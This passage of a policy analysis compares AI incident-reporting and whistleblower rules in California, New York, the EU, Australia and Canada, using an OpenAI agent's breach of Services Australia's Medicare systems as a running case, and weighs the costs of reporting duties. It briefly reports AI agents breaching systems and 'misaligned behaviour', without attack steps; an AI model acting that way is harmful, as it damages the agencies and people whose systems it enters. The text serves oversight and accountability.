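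Even if all four had applied, the improvement would have been modest. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut the wait from 83 days to 57, and a 15-day limit would have cut it to 69. A deadline that runs from when the developer discovers an incident can't shorten the time before discovery, which was the longer part here. Real-time monitoring could, so a law requiring developers to monitor their agents might have helped Services Australia more than a strict deadline. A report to officials in California or New York would have helped only if someone there had told the Australian government.

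The deadlines may be worth having anyway. For 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, the agency didn't know it had a weakness that other intruders could have used. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, but would now notify people even with partial information. A legal deadline would make that the normal practice for every developer.

### Protection for staff who report

Employees often know about a problem before regulators do, but they may lose their jobs for speaking up. California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal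 reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A support agent would probably not qualify, and contractors, who do much of the technology industry's content review, appear to be excluded. Even a covered employee who reported that a user was about to attack a school might not be reporting a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it. Other employment laws might protect that employee, but few people will want to study them before deciding whether to report.

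In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers more kinds of worker, but it too concerns breaches of law, and the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no breach to report. Workers like them need legal protection less than they need managers who listen to their concerns.

### Planned laws in Australia and Canada

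After the Medicare breach, the Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which applies to incidents such as misaligned behaviour and cyberattacks by agents. Such reporting would cover much smaller incidents than SB 53 does. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date.

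The Australian government has said that more changes will follow. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for not promptly reporting cybersecurity incidents to the government. Officials will also consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to disclose breaches by their agents, though such a duty is easier to support before its details are written.

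Canada's Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, deals more directly with complaints from ordinary users. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*, chatbot operators would have to assess users' reports of harmful content within 24 hours and disclose each report, its circumstances and what they did about it. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. The bill was not yet law when that summary appeared, and later regulations would settle many of the details.

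If Parliament passes the bill in that form, it would address delayed and filtered feedback more directly than any of the four rules in force or about to take effect. An official could compare the number of complaints about a harm with the company's response, and notice if the company had dropped a whole category of complaints. Operators would also have to give users tools for flagging content, and the public could complain to a new Digital Safety Commission, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*.

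It is unclear which chatbots the bill would cover. *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, by the law firm Osler, concludes that ChatGPT and Claude meet four of the five parts of the definition. The fifth is whether people can use the system to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Since the bill requires only that a system be capable of this, general-purpose assistants may well qualify even if their developers never intended that use.

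In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) had earlier objected to using Canada's previous online safety bill for chatbots. He noted that the bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, and that both limits were there to protect privacy. Finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges.

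Bill C-34 partly answers this objection. It covers chatbots, but Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* explains that the bill does not require operators to search for harmful content. Relying on users' reports protects their privacy. It also means the 24-hour rule would not have helped at Tumbler Ridge, because a user planning an attack will not report the conversation. The commission could issue guidance on when a company should contact the police, which might lead to the uniform standards Geist suggested.

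### The costs of more reporting

A duty to report can lead companies to report too much. If a company faces a fine for each dangerous user it fails to refer, and none for referring harmless users, its safest course is to refer everyone the software flags. In the earlier hypothetical example, the police received reports on 72 people who were planning an attack and 100 who were not when the company used the looser threshold. Referring everyone flagged would raise those numbers to 90 and about 10,000. The police would receive about 550 more reports on harmless people for each additional planner, and might start to ignore the company's reports.

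Someone with frightening thoughts may confide in a chatbot because it seems private, and might stop if they knew the police were likely to visit. Reviewers would then no longer see the warning signs they were meant to pass on under the duty. This is the best practical argument for Geist's caution, though nobody seems to have measured how many users would stop confiding.

Short deadlines reduce the attention each complaint gets. Suppose a chatbot company receives 12,000 complaints a day and spends five minutes on each. That is 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. If a news story doubles complaints overnight, the same staff can meet a 24-hour limit only by spending half as long on each one. The company would comply with the law but misread more complaints. FLARE-AI could also add to the workload, since a report sent to 20 recipients needs 20 people to read it. A rule that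 gave urgent complaints a day and the rest a week would probably work better than a single limit.

Early notification also has a drawback, because the first account of an incident is often wrong. Services Australia's staff spent several days validating OpenAI's claim even though they had a description of the method. A vaguer warning in August might have taken longer to check, and some such warnings will turn out to be mistaken. A false alarm is a nuisance for an agency with security staff on duty around the clock, but a small clinic might have to pay a consultant to investigate a break-in that never happened. Even so, a false alarm usually does an organization less harm than a vulnerability left open for a month.

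Victims may also want less disclosure than the public does. Information Age reports that the Services Australia official dealing with the breach planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. His reason was fair, because publicity can attract other intruders before a repair is complete. But an agency that has left a weakness in its website also has an interest in keeping quiet, so a law should probably set a deadline for telling the public regardless.

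A duty to report problems can discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to search old records, and a company that never searches will have nothing to disclose. Severe penalties could make this worse, particularly if an engineer's note about a strange log entry could become evidence in a criminal prosecution. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. The American aviation reporting system offers similar protection. For developers, the protection would need to come with a duty to search, since otherwise the company that keeps the worst records would face the least risk of penalties.
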